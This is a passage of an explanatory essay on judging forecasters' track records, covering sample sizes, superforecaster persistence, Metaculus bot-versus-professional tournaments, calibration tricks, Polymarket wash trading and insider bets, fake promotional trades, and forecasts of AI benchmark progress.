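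The effect of luck on an average score shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. After 100 questions it is typically 0.01, as large as the difference in skill. MacKay (2025) calculates in *Who has the best probabilities?* that a weaker forecaster like Pia beats a stronger one like Omar about 16% of the time over 100 questions and about 2% over 400.

The same reasoning applies to any two forecasters who answered the same questions. Subtract one person's score from the other's on each question. Let g be the average of these differences and s their typical spread from question to question. After N questions, the chance error in the average is s/√N. A common standard is that a gap should be at least twice its chance error, which requires

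N = (2s / g)².

If the gap halves and the spread stays the same, the number of questions needed quadruples. The table applies the formula to events with probabilities near 50%.

| Better forecaster is off by | Worse forecaster is off by | Gap in average Brier score (g) | Spread (s) | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 20 points | 0.04 | 0.20 | 100 |
| 0 points | 10 points | 0.01 | 0.10 | 400 |
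| 0 points | 5 points | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 1,600 |
| 10 points | 15 points | 0.0125 | 0.18 | about 830 |

The last row assumes that the two forecasters' errors are unrelated. Even with this many questions, the measured gap will fall short of the standard about half the time, because luck is as likely to shrink the gap as to widen it. Fewer questions are enough when the true probabilities are far from 50%. If the true probability is always 10%, Omar and Pia need about 144 questions instead of 400.

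The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, unlike the 40 policy questions that all depended on one election.

Comparing people who answered different questions takes even longer. Aldous uses a model contest of 100 events whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 5% to 95%. Luck typically moves the average score by about 0.018, even for a forecaster who knows all of these probabilities. Two such forecasters who answered different sets of 100 questions would typically finish about 0.02 apart, although they are equally good. That is twice the difference between Omar and Pia.

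The mathematics department at the University of York runs forecasting contests on football tournaments. MacKay won the first, on the 64 matches of the 2010 World Cup, using rough estimates. He beat the runner-up, who had copied the bookmakers' odds, by a margin of 0.002. His rule of thumb is that a winner is almost certainly the best forecaster only if the margin is more than 0.02, so he concluded that he had probably been lucky. He did much worse in later contests, once his colleagues began using the football authorities' data.

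### Why the winner is often not the best forecaster

In a contest between two people, the better forecaster usually wins. Aldous simulated contests of 100 questions and found that a forecaster typically off by 10 points beat one typically off by 15 in 78% of them, and one typically off by 20 in 92%. He then simulated contests with 300 entrants whose typical errors were spread evenly from 0 to 30 points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate entrant, and the few most accurate entrants never won.

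This happens because the best forecasters all give nearly the same probabilities and so get nearly the same score. Omar always scores 0.25 on coin-toss questions, as would anyone who knew the true probabilities. If 100 people like Pia also enter, each leaning one way or the other at random, about 16 of them will beat him, and the best will typically score about 0.235. Everyone in this example reports what they believe, so this problem is separate from the deliberate gambling that prizes encourage.

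The effect weakens when nobody in the contest is very accurate. With typical errors of 15 to 45 points, the better entrants in Aldous's simulations won more often, though he thinks people would expect them to win more reliably than they did. The pattern was much the same for the top ten finishers.

Aldous considers his assumption that entrants make independent errors especially unrealistic. Real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, which can make them much easier to rank. If the true probability is always 50%, and one person always says 60% and another 65%, then by the formula above only 64 questions are needed to tell them apart. A real contest is therefore probably better at finding its best forecaster than his most striking simulation suggests. Even so, several finishes near the top are better evidence of skill than a single first place.

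### The Good Judgment Project

The best evidence that forecasting skill lasts comes from a four-year contest. *Developing Decision-Making Expertise in Professional Sports Staff* describes how IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, invited five university-based teams in 2011 to answer hundreds of questions. One was whether North Korea would launch a multi-stage missile before 10 May 2014. More than 25,000 people made well over a million predictions (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016, *Superforecasting*).

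Each team recruited its own forecasters and chose how to combine their answers. IARPA scored the combined forecasts by Brier score over the whole time the questions were open. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, also ran experiments that randomly assigned people to receive training or none, and to work alone, in teams or in prediction markets.

According to passages from Tetlock's book quoted in Slate Star Codex's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of "Superforecasting"*, the Good Judgment Project beat a control group of untrained people working alone by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, after which IARPA dropped the other teams. These margins are weak evidence of individual skill, because much of the advantage came from how the project combined forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues credit their statistical method with a 35% improvement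 over a simple average, and recruitment, training and teamwork with about 10% each.

The evidence about individuals comes from the project's top 2% of forecasters, the "superforecasters", whom it put into elite teams each year. In the second year, there were five teams of 12, and the superforecasters' averaged forecasts beat the accuracy target that IARPA had set for the fourth year. Some of the experts Tetlock and colleagues had consulted beforehand predicted that the lucky winners would soon fall back towards the average.

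If luck alone had put those 60 people in the top 2%, only one or two of them would have been there again a year later. AI Impacts reports that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, which luck alone can't plausibly explain.

The project's own accounts differ from AI Impacts on whether the superforecasters regressed to the mean, the tendency for extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Tetlock and colleagues write that they did not, and *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* likewise describes them as defying expectations of regression two years in a row. AI Impacts found some regression, and gives a correlation of about 0.65 between forecasters' results in consecutive years. At that correlation, a forecaster would on average keep about 65% of their lead over the typical participant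 the next year.

Both can be true because the superforecasters' circumstances changed after they were selected. They gained skilled teammates, practice and a flattering title, which may have raised their accuracy by about as much as regression lowered it. The figures fit this explanation. If scores followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.65 would keep only about a quarter of the top 2% in the top 2% the next year, far fewer than 70%.

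The project didn't randomly choose which top forecasters to promote, so it can't separate their skill from the effects of promotion. Tetlock and colleagues wanted later tournaments to test how well superforecasters would have done without the label, and how well ordinary forecasters would have done if someone had told them they were "late bloomers".

Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts from the tournament, made by 743 participants on 199 events over two years, and also found forecasting skill surprisingly consistent over time. In a review of a decade of such research, Atanasov (2023) notes more recent evidence that a crowd's accuracy may depend more on its members' skill than on how their forecasts are combined.

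Some of that skill may be effort. A participant who answered the forum question *Are "superforecasters" a real phenomenon?* wrote that many of the poorer performers had stopped forecasting, so their forecasts went out of date, while the best checked the news often. He and his teammates sometimes updated a forecast after the outcome was already clear but before the question closed, which noticeably improved their scores. Diligence is as useful as talent to someone hiring a forecaster to follow a list of questions, but it is less relevant to an offhand prediction the same person makes in an interview.

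### Bots against professionals

Metaculus's spring 2026 bot tournament shows how hard it is to rank forecasters even with hundreds of questions. From January to April, 173 bots answered 297 scored questions, each open for only an hour and a half. The top ten averaged between 13.2 and 18.9 peer points per question, with 95% confidence intervals about 8.5 points wide. The interval for the winner, GreeneiBot2, was 15.2 to 22.6, which overlapped the tenth-placed bot's interval of 9.2 to 18.6. Metaculus concluded that none of the ten clearly stood out from the others.

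Two other bots had average scores good enough for the top five but finished 21st and 41st, because Metaculus ranks by total score and they had answered only 137 and 51 questions. Their high averages may have come from skill or luck.

Metaculus also tested whether the best bots could match people. Ten professional forecasters, chosen for their past results on the site, answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus combined their forecasts into one team forecast and did the same for ten bots. The bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts, so they couldn't copy them.

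Metaculus ranked the bots on the 198 scored questions that the professionals did not answer, then compared the top ten with the professionals on the other 99. A bot's score on any set of questions is part skill and part luck, so picking the highest scores favors lucky bots as well as skilled ones. Choosing the ten bots by their results on the same 99 questions would have counted that luck as skill, which would have been unfair to the professionals. A bot that was lucky on the 198 questions had no reason to be lucky again on the 99 used for the comparison.

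In the published rankings, four of the ten bots on the team were not among the ten best bots on the 99 shared questions. If Metaculus had picked the team from the full leaderboard, cassi and jonahSingerbot would have replaced laertes and nostreambot. The two replacements ranked fourth and sixth among the bots on the shared questions, so the team would have looked better partly because it was chosen using the questions meant to test it.

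The professionals beat the bot team by an average of 1.25 points per question. The 95% interval ran from 4.87 points in the professionals' favour to 2.37 in the bots' favour. If the two teams were equally good, an average gap of at least 1.25 points in either direction would appear about half the time. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were bigger.

That interval implies that the difference between the teams varied by about 18 points from question to question. By the formula above, confirming a true gap of 1.25 points would take (2 × 18 / 1.25)² questions, or more than 800. At 99 questions a season and three seasons a year, that is nearly three years of tournaments, during which the bots would keep changing.

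The next season, held over the summer, had 274 bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won again, by 0.26 points, a margin that luck could easily produce. The change since spring was not statistically significant either. The table shows the bot team's average score against the professionals in every season that included the comparison. The summer interval is estimated from the reported significance test.

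| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −7 to 6 |

Metaculus points out that a constant gap of about 15 points fits all of the first four results, although in order they might seem to show the bots getting worse. The improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is much too large to be luck, since the two intervals don't come close to overlapping.

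Two teams can be "statistically indistinguishable" because they are equally good or because there are too few questions to tell them apart. Metaculus warns against calling its spring result a tie. The same caution applies to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which reports that several models are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A narrow interval around zero for the difference in scores would be good evidence of parity, while a wide one mainly shows that the test had too few questions.

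The more entries a leaderboard has, the more likely it is that some will look skilled by luck. If all 527 ForecastBench entries that Dominus checked were exactly as good as the market price, a conventional 5% test would still wrongly find a difference for about 26 of them. He therefore required stronger evidence from each entry before saying that it had beaten the market.

Metaculus surveyed bot builders to find out what made a bot succeed. It tested 33 features, and four passed the usual 5% significance threshold. None passed after it adjusted for the number of tests, so those four results may have been due to chance.

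### Passing a calibration test without knowing anything

A long record helps only if the test rewards knowledge, and a calibration test doesn't. Ada, who forecast a 30% chance of rain every morning, at least had to know how often it rains in her town. The statistician Dean Foster and the economist Rakesh Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster doesn't need to know even that. Their method chooses probabilities using only past forecasts and outcomes, and its forecasts will be well calibrated in the long run whatever happens.

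The method has to involve chance. Suppose an opponent controls the weather and makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and stay dry otherwise. A forecaster with a predictable rule will always be badly wrong. But if the forecaster picks between numbers at random, the opponent has to choose the weather without knowing which number will come up.

The shortest proof, which the game theorist Sergiu Hart devised in 1995, treats forecasting as a game:

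1. Nature chooses the weather, the forecaster chooses the probabilities, and the forecaster's loss is the calibration error at the end.
2. Suppose nature had to announce its strategy first. The forecaster could then work out the chance of rain each day and state it, rounded to the nearest permitted number. Over many days, these forecasts would be well calibrated.
3. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, covers finite games in which one player's loss is the other's gain. If both players can choose their moves at random, neither gains an advantage when the other has to commit first.
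4. The forecaster must therefore have a random strategy that does equally well when nature announces nothing.

Hart also showed that 1,000 forecasts are enough to guarantee an expected calibration error of at most ten percentage points.

His argument proves that such a strategy exists but doesn't provide one. Foster published a simple one in 1999. The forecaster tracks how often it rained after each number. If one number has been exactly right so far, the forecaster says it again. Otherwise, because it can't rain on fewer than 0% or more than 100% of days, there must be two neighbouring numbers where it has rained too often after the lower and too seldom after the higher, and the forecaster chooses between them at random.

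For example, suppose it rained on six of the ten days with a 40% forecast, two more than expected, and on four of the ten days with a 50% forecast, one fewer than expected. The forecaster now chooses at random, saying 40% with probability one third and 50% with probability two thirds. Rain would increase the error at 40% and reduce the error at 50%, and a dry day would do the opposite. The odds balance these effects, so on average the total squared error hardly grows, whatever the weather. Repeating this every day makes the calibration error, as a share of all days, shrink towards zero.

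Few public forecasters are likely to go to this trouble, but a cruder version is easy. Suppose someone has made 20 forecasts of 70%, and 16 of the events happened, which is 80%. They can add three forecasts of 70% on things that are almost certain not to happen. If none of the three happens, the total is 16 of 23, or just under 70%, and the calibration chart looks nearly perfect, but their average Brier score has worsened from 0.17 to 0.21.

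Comparing forecasters on the same questions resists both tricks because it also rewards discrimination, which is how Ben beat Ada on the Brier score although both were perfectly calibrated. A calibration test compares a forecaster's numbers only with the outcomes, and the testers don't know the true probabilities. An informed rival's forecasts are close to those probabilities, and an ignorant forecaster can't match those forecasts by adjusting a tally.

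In *Comparative Testing of Experts* (2008), the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein proved that when one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a simple comparison of their records can identify which one, with any desired reliability, after a fixed number of forecasts. If neither knows anything, the comparison may still put one of them ahead by luck.

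## Trading profits as a track record

A trader who buys a share at 60 cents makes money on average only if the event is more than 60% likely, so steady profits in a prediction market seem to show that the trader knows more than the crowd.

A trade also looks like an ideal entry in a track record, because it has a date, costs money if it's wrong, and can't be deleted. Polymarket's trades are recorded on Polygon, a public blockchain, so anyone can download them. In *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected all 67.7 million trades made on Polymarket's main exchange from November 2022 to October 2025. These came from 1.33 million wallets, which are accounts that the blockchain identifies by a 42-character string.

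Outsiders can see Polymarket's complete trading records on the blockchain, but not who owns each wallet. Polymarket didn't check identities or charge trading fees when Sirolly and colleagues wrote, so one person could cheaply run hundreds of wallets. Its rival Kalshi does check identities but doesn't show them to outsiders, and Beyoud (2025) notes in *Polymarket volume inflated by ‘artificial’ activity, study finds* that Kalshi's trading data is not freely available to researchers.

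### When profit matches accuracy

Profit can measure accuracy exactly if the trader follows a fixed rule about how much to buy. Let c be the market price, p the trader's own probability, and x the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The trader's Brier score beats the price's by

(c − x)² − (p − x)² = 2(p − c)(x − (p + c)/2).

The right-hand side is also the profit from buying 2(p − c) shares at an average price halfway between c and p. Suppose the price is 60 cents and Quinn thinks the event is 80% likely. She buys 0.4 shares at an average of 70 cents. If the event happens, she makes 0.4 × 0.30 = $0.12, and her Brier score is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12 better than the price's. If it doesn't happen, she loses $0.28, and her Brier score is 0.28 worse than the price's.

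Real traders choose their own stakes, so their profits can depend more on how much they bet than on how often they are right. Suppose Rosa and Sam each make ten bets at even odds. Rosa stakes $100 every time, wins six and makes $200. Sam loses nine bets of $100, wins one of $10,000 and makes $9,100. Sam may have known which bet to trust, but a single win isn't enough to show that.

### Other ways to make money

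A trader can profit from a prediction that turns out wrong. Someone who buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 on a rumour makes 20 cents a share even if the event never happens. That profit comes from either luck or skill at predicting other traders.

Market makers profit without predicting much. A market maker might offer to buy shares at 48 cents and sell them at 52, earning 4 cents whatever the outcome if other traders accept both offers. Market makers need a reasonable idea of the right price, because better-informed traders will otherwise take advantage of them, but their profit comes mainly from being available to trade.

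Posting offers instead of accepting other people's seems to be a large part of success on Polymarket. In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues studied 588 million trades worth $67 billion. They found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits, and that successful traders tended to post offers. Edelstein (2026), in *Study*, describes an earlier version of the paper, in which about 71% of users had lost money. A user who only posted offers was nearly 36 percentage points less likely to lose money than one who only accepted them.

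Edelstein also reports that the top 2% of traders bought contracts that ended up worth 8 to 15 cents more than they paid, and concludes that the winners weren't lucky. That doesn't follow, because selecting the most profitable traders also selects for luck. As with forecasters, a better test is whether the same people keep winning. Akey and colleagues found that monthly results were modestly persistent, but warned that this may reflect how the sample was selected.

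*Whether Is Not When* (2026) uses groups of Polymarket contracts on the same event with different dates to measure profits from betting on whether something happens separately from profits from betting on when. Of 13,241 accounts with timing profits in at least five groups, 7.8% had results that passed a 5% significance test. Luck alone would produce about 5%, and the paper estimates that only 1.4% to 3.8% had real timing skill. It found almost no accounts with skill at predicting whether events would happen.

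Skill at timing lasted for some of the more active traders. Among accounts that had traded in at least ten groups, 22.5% of those selected on their earlier results passed the test on their later ones, compared with 9.0% of the others. These accounts also posted offers for 62% of their volume, compared with 36% for other accounts, so some of their advantage may come from how they trade.

Some traders bet correctly because they control the outcome, which is no evidence of forecasting ability. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American prediction markets, ordered former congressman George Santos to pay $35,000 to settle claims that he manipulated a market on whether he would attend the 2026 State of the Union address, according to Law360's *CFTC Fines George Santos Over Prediction Market Trades*.

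### Why a high win rate proves little

Traders often advertise the share of their bets that won. This number depends mostly on the prices they paid. A contract that costs 95 cents at a fair price wins 95% of the time, earning 5 cents, and loses 95 cents the other 5% of the time. The average profit is

0.95 × $0.05 − 0.05 × $0.95 = 0.

The table assumes that every price is fair, so no trader in it has any skill or makes any money on average.

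| Price paid | Win rate | Gain from a win | Loss from a defeat | Chance of winning 20 bets in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | 50% | 50 cents | 50 cents | about 1 in a million |
| 80 cents | 80% | 20 cents | 80 cents | 1% |
| 95 cents | 95% | 5 cents | 95 cents | 36% |
| 99 cents | 99% | 1 cent | 99 cents | 82% |

More than a third of people who buy twenty 95-cent contracts will have a perfect record and a small profit, but one later loss would erase the profit from nineteen wins.

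A low win rate can hide skill. A trader who buys 10-cent contracts on events with a 15% chance loses 85% of the time, but makes an average of 50% on the money staked. It is more useful to compare the win rate with the average price paid. Someone who paid an average of 70 cents and won 78% of the time over hundreds of unrelated bets probably had better information or judgment than the market.

A win rate can also leave out losses. On Polymarket, traders have to redeem winning shares to collect their money, but they can leave worthless shares in their wallets indefinitely. A win rate that counts only redeemed positions would therefore be close to 100% for everyone.

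### The French trader

In the autumn of 2024, a French trader who called himself Théo bet more than $30 million through several Polymarket accounts that Donald Trump would win the US presidential election, and made tens of millions of dollars. He told the Wall Street Journal that he distrusted ordinary polls and had paid for surveys asking people how they expected their neighbours to vote.

Théo had a reason for his forecast and risked a fortune on it, so he clearly believed it. But his profit is much weaker evidence of his accuracy than its size suggests. Suppose the price was 60 cents and his surveys justified 90%. His win was then 1.5 times as likely as it would have been if the market was right, whether he bet $30 or $30 million.

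He also bet on the popular vote and on individual states, but a single polling error could decide all of these bets, so they count as little more than one success. His accounts could also make one success look like several, since several wallets with large profits look like several people who independently predicted the result. He had no need to hide a losing account, as in a Sybil attack, because all of his accounts were on the same side. A large buyer may use several accounts to avoid attention, since other traders raise their prices when they notice a large buyer.

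### Trades between linked wallets

In a wash trade, the same person or group takes both sides, so money changes hands without anyone taking a risk. Wash trading makes a market or an account look busier than it is, and American law prohibits it. The most detailed attempt to measure it on Polymarket is a study by Sirolly and colleagues at Columbia University and Barnard College, which first appeared in November 2025.

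An obvious approach would be to look for two wallets that pass the same shares back and forth. Sirolly and colleagues found this too limited, because wash traders also use long chains of wallets, and outsiders sometimes accept an offer meant for an accomplice. They instead looked for groups of wallets that rarely hold on to a bet and rarely trade with anyone else:

1. Give each wallet a score from 0 to 1, equal to the share of its trading that took place in markets where it closed out a position. A position counts as closed when at least 99.5% of it is gone.
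2. Replace the score with the average of two numbers: the wallet's original score and the mean score of the wallets it traded with, giving more weight to those it traded with most. Repeat until the scores stop changing, which took 12 rounds.
3. In each market, choose a cut-off between 0.80 and 0.99 that best separates the high-scoring wallets from everyone else. Flag a trade if both wallets score above the cut-off.

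The second step protects honest market makers, who also close their positions quickly. A market maker starts with a score near 1, but if its customers average 0.2, it ends at about (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6. A wallet that trades only with other wallets scoring 1 stays at 1.

In one market on the size of the Republican margin in Pennsylvania, two wallets called MAY175 and MAY176 traded the same 7,291 shares about 90 times in half an hour. They and three other wallets produced 57% of the shares traded in that market.

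The method flagged about 24% of all the shares ever traded on Polymarket, and 14% of wallets had most of their volume flagged. The share varied by subject:

| Type of market | Share of volume flagged as likely wash trading |
|---|---|
| Sports | 45% |
| Elections | 17% |
| Politics | 12% |
| Crypto | 3% |

The weekly figure peaked at nearly 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and was back up to about 20% in early October. Beyoud reports that the researchers don't suggest Polymarket was responsible. They suspect users wanted to look active in case the company gave its most frequent traders free digital tokens, as crypto companies often do.

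These are estimates, since nobody has a list of confirmed wash trades to check them against. The method missed all the trades within one group of 1,816 wallets that the researchers had identified by other means, partly because the group's central wallet always kept some shares. It also found no wash trading in the main Trump and Harris markets of 2024, because no cut-off cleanly separated the suspicious wallets from the rest. The research firm Chaos Labs had estimated that around a third of trading in the presidential market was wash trading, according to Fortune (2024).

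Most wash trading would not produce an impressive record, because the wallets end up with almost no profit. One of them traded more than a million shares in 33 markets and made exactly zero. But linked wallets can also give one wallet a profit by taking opposite sides of a bet. Before a baseball game between the Mets and the Yankees, a wallet called Mazric bought 33,970 shares at 56 cents while a linked wallet, Therzia, took the other side at 44 cents. Both held their shares until the end, when Mazric made about $14,900 and Therzia lost the same amount.

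The two belonged to a group of 514 wallets that together gained only $1,347, while the typical wallet gained or lost about $17,000. Sirolly and colleagues think the group was disguising its wash trades. The same method would work for someone imitating the dishonest stockbroker.

### Wallets that win long shots

Someone can open an anonymous wallet, win an unlikely bet, withdraw the money and abandon the wallet at almost no cost. The wallet then has a perfect record of one bet, and if the owner had inside information, leaving quickly makes them harder to find.

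The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a research group, has looked for insiders in Polymarket's data. Its *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (April 2026) defines a long shot as a bet of at least $2,500 at 35 cents or less. If prices are accurate, these bets should win at most 35% of the time. They won 14% of the time across the whole site and 25% in political markets, but 52% in markets on military and defence events.

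The clearest case was the American strike on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. In the hours before it, traders placed 19 long-shot bets totaling $164,292 on the correct date. Eight wallets made a combined $1.8 million, although the military used decoy bombers and stealth aircraft to hide the strike's timing. In April 2026, American prosecutors charged a member of the military with using classified information to bet on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

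*Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026), an August follow-up by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, examined 78,496 long-shot bets and classified 12,355 wallets as potential insiders (556), high-volume traders (3,278), bots (760) or small accounts (7,761). It also identified 152 suspicious wallets in military markets.

Insiders probably explain some of these wins, but luck is another possible explanation. If 10,000 wallets each made a single long-shot bet with a 14% chance of winning, about 1,400 would have a perfect record. Luck is a weaker explanation for the 52% figure because it includes the losing bets.

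However, the military bets weren't independent. One strike can settle many markets at once, and all 19 bets on the Iran strike won together. A few surprising attacks could therefore raise the success rate a lot. Eight wallets may also belong to fewer than eight people.

Some winners may also have reacted quickly to public information, such as flight-tracking data or early reports of explosions. The Collective found more winning long shots than losing ones in most of the last twelve hours before military markets closed. Those markets can close early because the event has happened, so part of this excess may come from traders who saw the news before the price adjusted. Others may have copied a suspicious bet, since every trade is public, and copying can give a trader the same record as an insider without any secret information.

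Which explanation is right may not matter to someone choosing a forecaster, because an officer who knew about one raid can't be expected to forecast the next election well.

### Winning bets that never happened

Most people see a trader's success in a video or screenshot and never look up the trader's wallet. *They Looked Like They Were Getting Rich on Polymarket* (Long, Ostroff and colleagues, 2026), published in the Wall Street Journal in June, showed that Polymarket had taken advantage of this. It examined 1,105 promotional videos that ten social media creators posted between December 2025 and mid-May 2026. In 778 of the videos, creators appeared to place bets totaling $1.9 million, and all of the bets were fake.

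Polymarket built near-perfect copies of its website and told creators to film themselves trading on them. One copy had the address poiymarket.com, which looks like polymarket.com when the "i" is capitalized. Creators said the company told them not to disclose their payments, often $2,000 or $3,000 a month, and reviewed their videos before they went up.

The reporters found more than a dozen small differences between the copies and the real site. In one video, the buttons for a football match read "YES" and "NIR", short for Northern Ireland, instead of "YES" and "NO". They used Polymarket's public trading data to work out what would have happened to the bets. One college student celebrated winning $100,000 because Trump said "McDonald's" in January, but the clip of Trump was two months old. More than 50 real accounts made that bet, and all lost. Across the 118 videos that showed wins, creators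 appeared to make almost $900,000, but the same bets would have lost more than $166,000 on the real site.

Polymarket took down the misspelled site after the Journal asked about it. The company said it would audit its promotional content.

On 25 June, Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff asked the CFTC whether it was investigating and whether a prediction market may lawfully use simulated trades in its advertising (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026). News outlets soon reported that the CFTC had opened an investigation, although The Defiant noted that the agency had not confirmed it. *Polymarket allegedly faked trades* (Grigera Naón, 2026) quotes a gaming lawyer who doubted that the CFTC would impose real consequences and expected private lawsuits instead.

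A group of consumer advocates sued Polymarket over the marketing, according to Law360's *Polymarket Tricks Young People Into Gambling, Suit Says*. Law360's *Polymarket Accused Of Using Fake Wins To Woo US Users* describes a proposed class action by a resident of Washington. New York's attorney general also sued the company in September, but for allegedly running illegal gambling, as *New York Sues Polymarket, Accuses It of Running an "Illegal Gambling" Operation* (Tangermann, 2026) reports.

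Viewers can protect themselves by asking for the wallet's address and looking up its trades. The owner can prove control of the wallet by signing a message with its secret key. Viewers still can't tell from these steps whether the same person owns other wallets that lost money.

### Accurate prices, unreliable records

Defenders of prediction markets can accept all of this and still argue that the prices are useful. According to Edelstein, events priced at 30 cents on Polymarket happened about 30% of the time, and those priced at 80 cents about 80%. A price can be accurate even if most traders are poor forecasters, as long as better forecasters bet enough money.

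*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) shows how this works on Kalshi. It groups traders by how many trades they made.

| Trades per person | Share of traders | Share of money traded | Return after fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −55.9% |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −9.6% |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −9.5% |
| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −1.6% |
| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +1.5% |

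People who made only one trade lost more than half their money but hardly affected prices. The most active 0.2% did most of the trading and were the only group to make a profit.

The problems with individual records do limited damage to prices. Wash trades add no information, but they needn't move the price far because most take place between the best buy and sell offers. Insider trading can make a price more accurate by pushing it towards what the insider knows. Théo's bets also moved prices towards the eventual result, regardless of whether his record shows skill.

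This defence is persuasive for well-traded markets, but it doesn't cover every price. Bets on military long shots won 52% of the time when their prices implied a 35% chance or less, so those prices were too low when the bets were made. *Whether Is Not When* found that Polymarket's prices carried little information about the date of an event. A price can also reflect guesses about how the judges will read the rules, as the dispute over Zelensky's suit showed.

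A site can also be well calibrated overall but have poor prices in its small markets, and trading volume is a bad guide to which markets are reliable. A market on whether Nicolae Ciucă would win Romania's 2024 presidential election was the fifth largest in Polymarket's history, with 326.5 million shares traded. Those shares were worth only $2.6 million because most cost a fraction of a cent. Sirolly and colleagues flagged 98.5% of the volume as likely wash trading. They recommend instead using open interest, the total value of shares that people still hold, because traders can't inflate it without limit by passing the same money around.

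## Checking predictions about AI capabilities

Predictions about what AI systems will be able to do should be easier to check than predictions about wars or elections. Researchers test the systems on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that produce a score, so a forecaster can name a benchmark, a score and a date. Several groups have collected such forecasts since 2021, compared them with the results, and found that people often expected too little progress. They also found that even a question about a test score can be hard to resolve.

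### Superforecasters and experts on the same questions

Between June and October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and pandemics, and the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Of the 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

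| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition maths problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams, from high school to postgraduate level) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
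| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated progress, but the experts were closer each time. Their forecasts made each result two to four times as likely as the superforecasters' did. If the results were independent, multiplying the four ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But all four results came from better language models, so the evidence is much weaker than that.

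Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts tied. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be luck. One reason for the tie is that the superforecasters came closer on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

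In all these examples, the superforecasters expected less change than the experts did, which made them less accurate than the experts on AI but more accurate on climate technology. A tournament with more AI questions might have put the experts ahead, so the overall tie is a poor guide to which group to trust about AI.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat the rule that extended the trend.

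### Does a good record in geopolitics carry over?

Superforecasters earned their title on geopolitical questions, where staying close to the base rate often works well because nothing dramatic happens before the deadline. Scores on AI benchmarks have risen fast, so the same caution can produce forecasts that are too low.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, notes that skill in one field doesn't necessarily transfer to others. A participant in the forum discussion *The case for AGI by 2030* complains that superforecasters proved themselves on near-term politics, but seem to know little about AI and made very poor forecasts of computing power. The tournament suggests that part of the skill does transfer, since superforecasters did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant.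 But superforecasters had no advantage over specialists, and did worse than them on AI.

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from the platform Hypermind of the best scores AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by the end of each June from 2022 to 2025. For June 2022, the forecasters predicted 12.7% on the MATH benchmark, but the best system reached 50.3%. Steinhardt then published his own forecasts for June 2023 in advance, with his reasons. The MATH score of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a lower score, and the score on the MMLU benchmark fell at the 66th.

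In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) ranked the Metaculus crowd and himself first, followed by the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters, and Hypermind. He was judging his own forecasts along with the others, and he had only two results to judge from. The tournament had asked about 2024 rather than 2023, so he had to compare its forecasts with what the Metaculus crowd expected a year later. The tournament's results have since supported his view that the experts were ahead of the superforecasters.

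The superforecasters' main mistake on MATH may have been missing the news that a language model called Minerva had raised the best score from 7% to 50% in July 2022. In the tournament's opening round, they gave only a 5% chance that the best score would pass 55% by 2024. Steinhardt thinks the experts may have done better simply because they heard about Minerva in time, and that some superforecasters may have run out of time to research the question. If so, a superforecaster who follows AI closely might do as well as an expert, but you can't tell from a record in geopolitics whether a forecaster follows AI closely.

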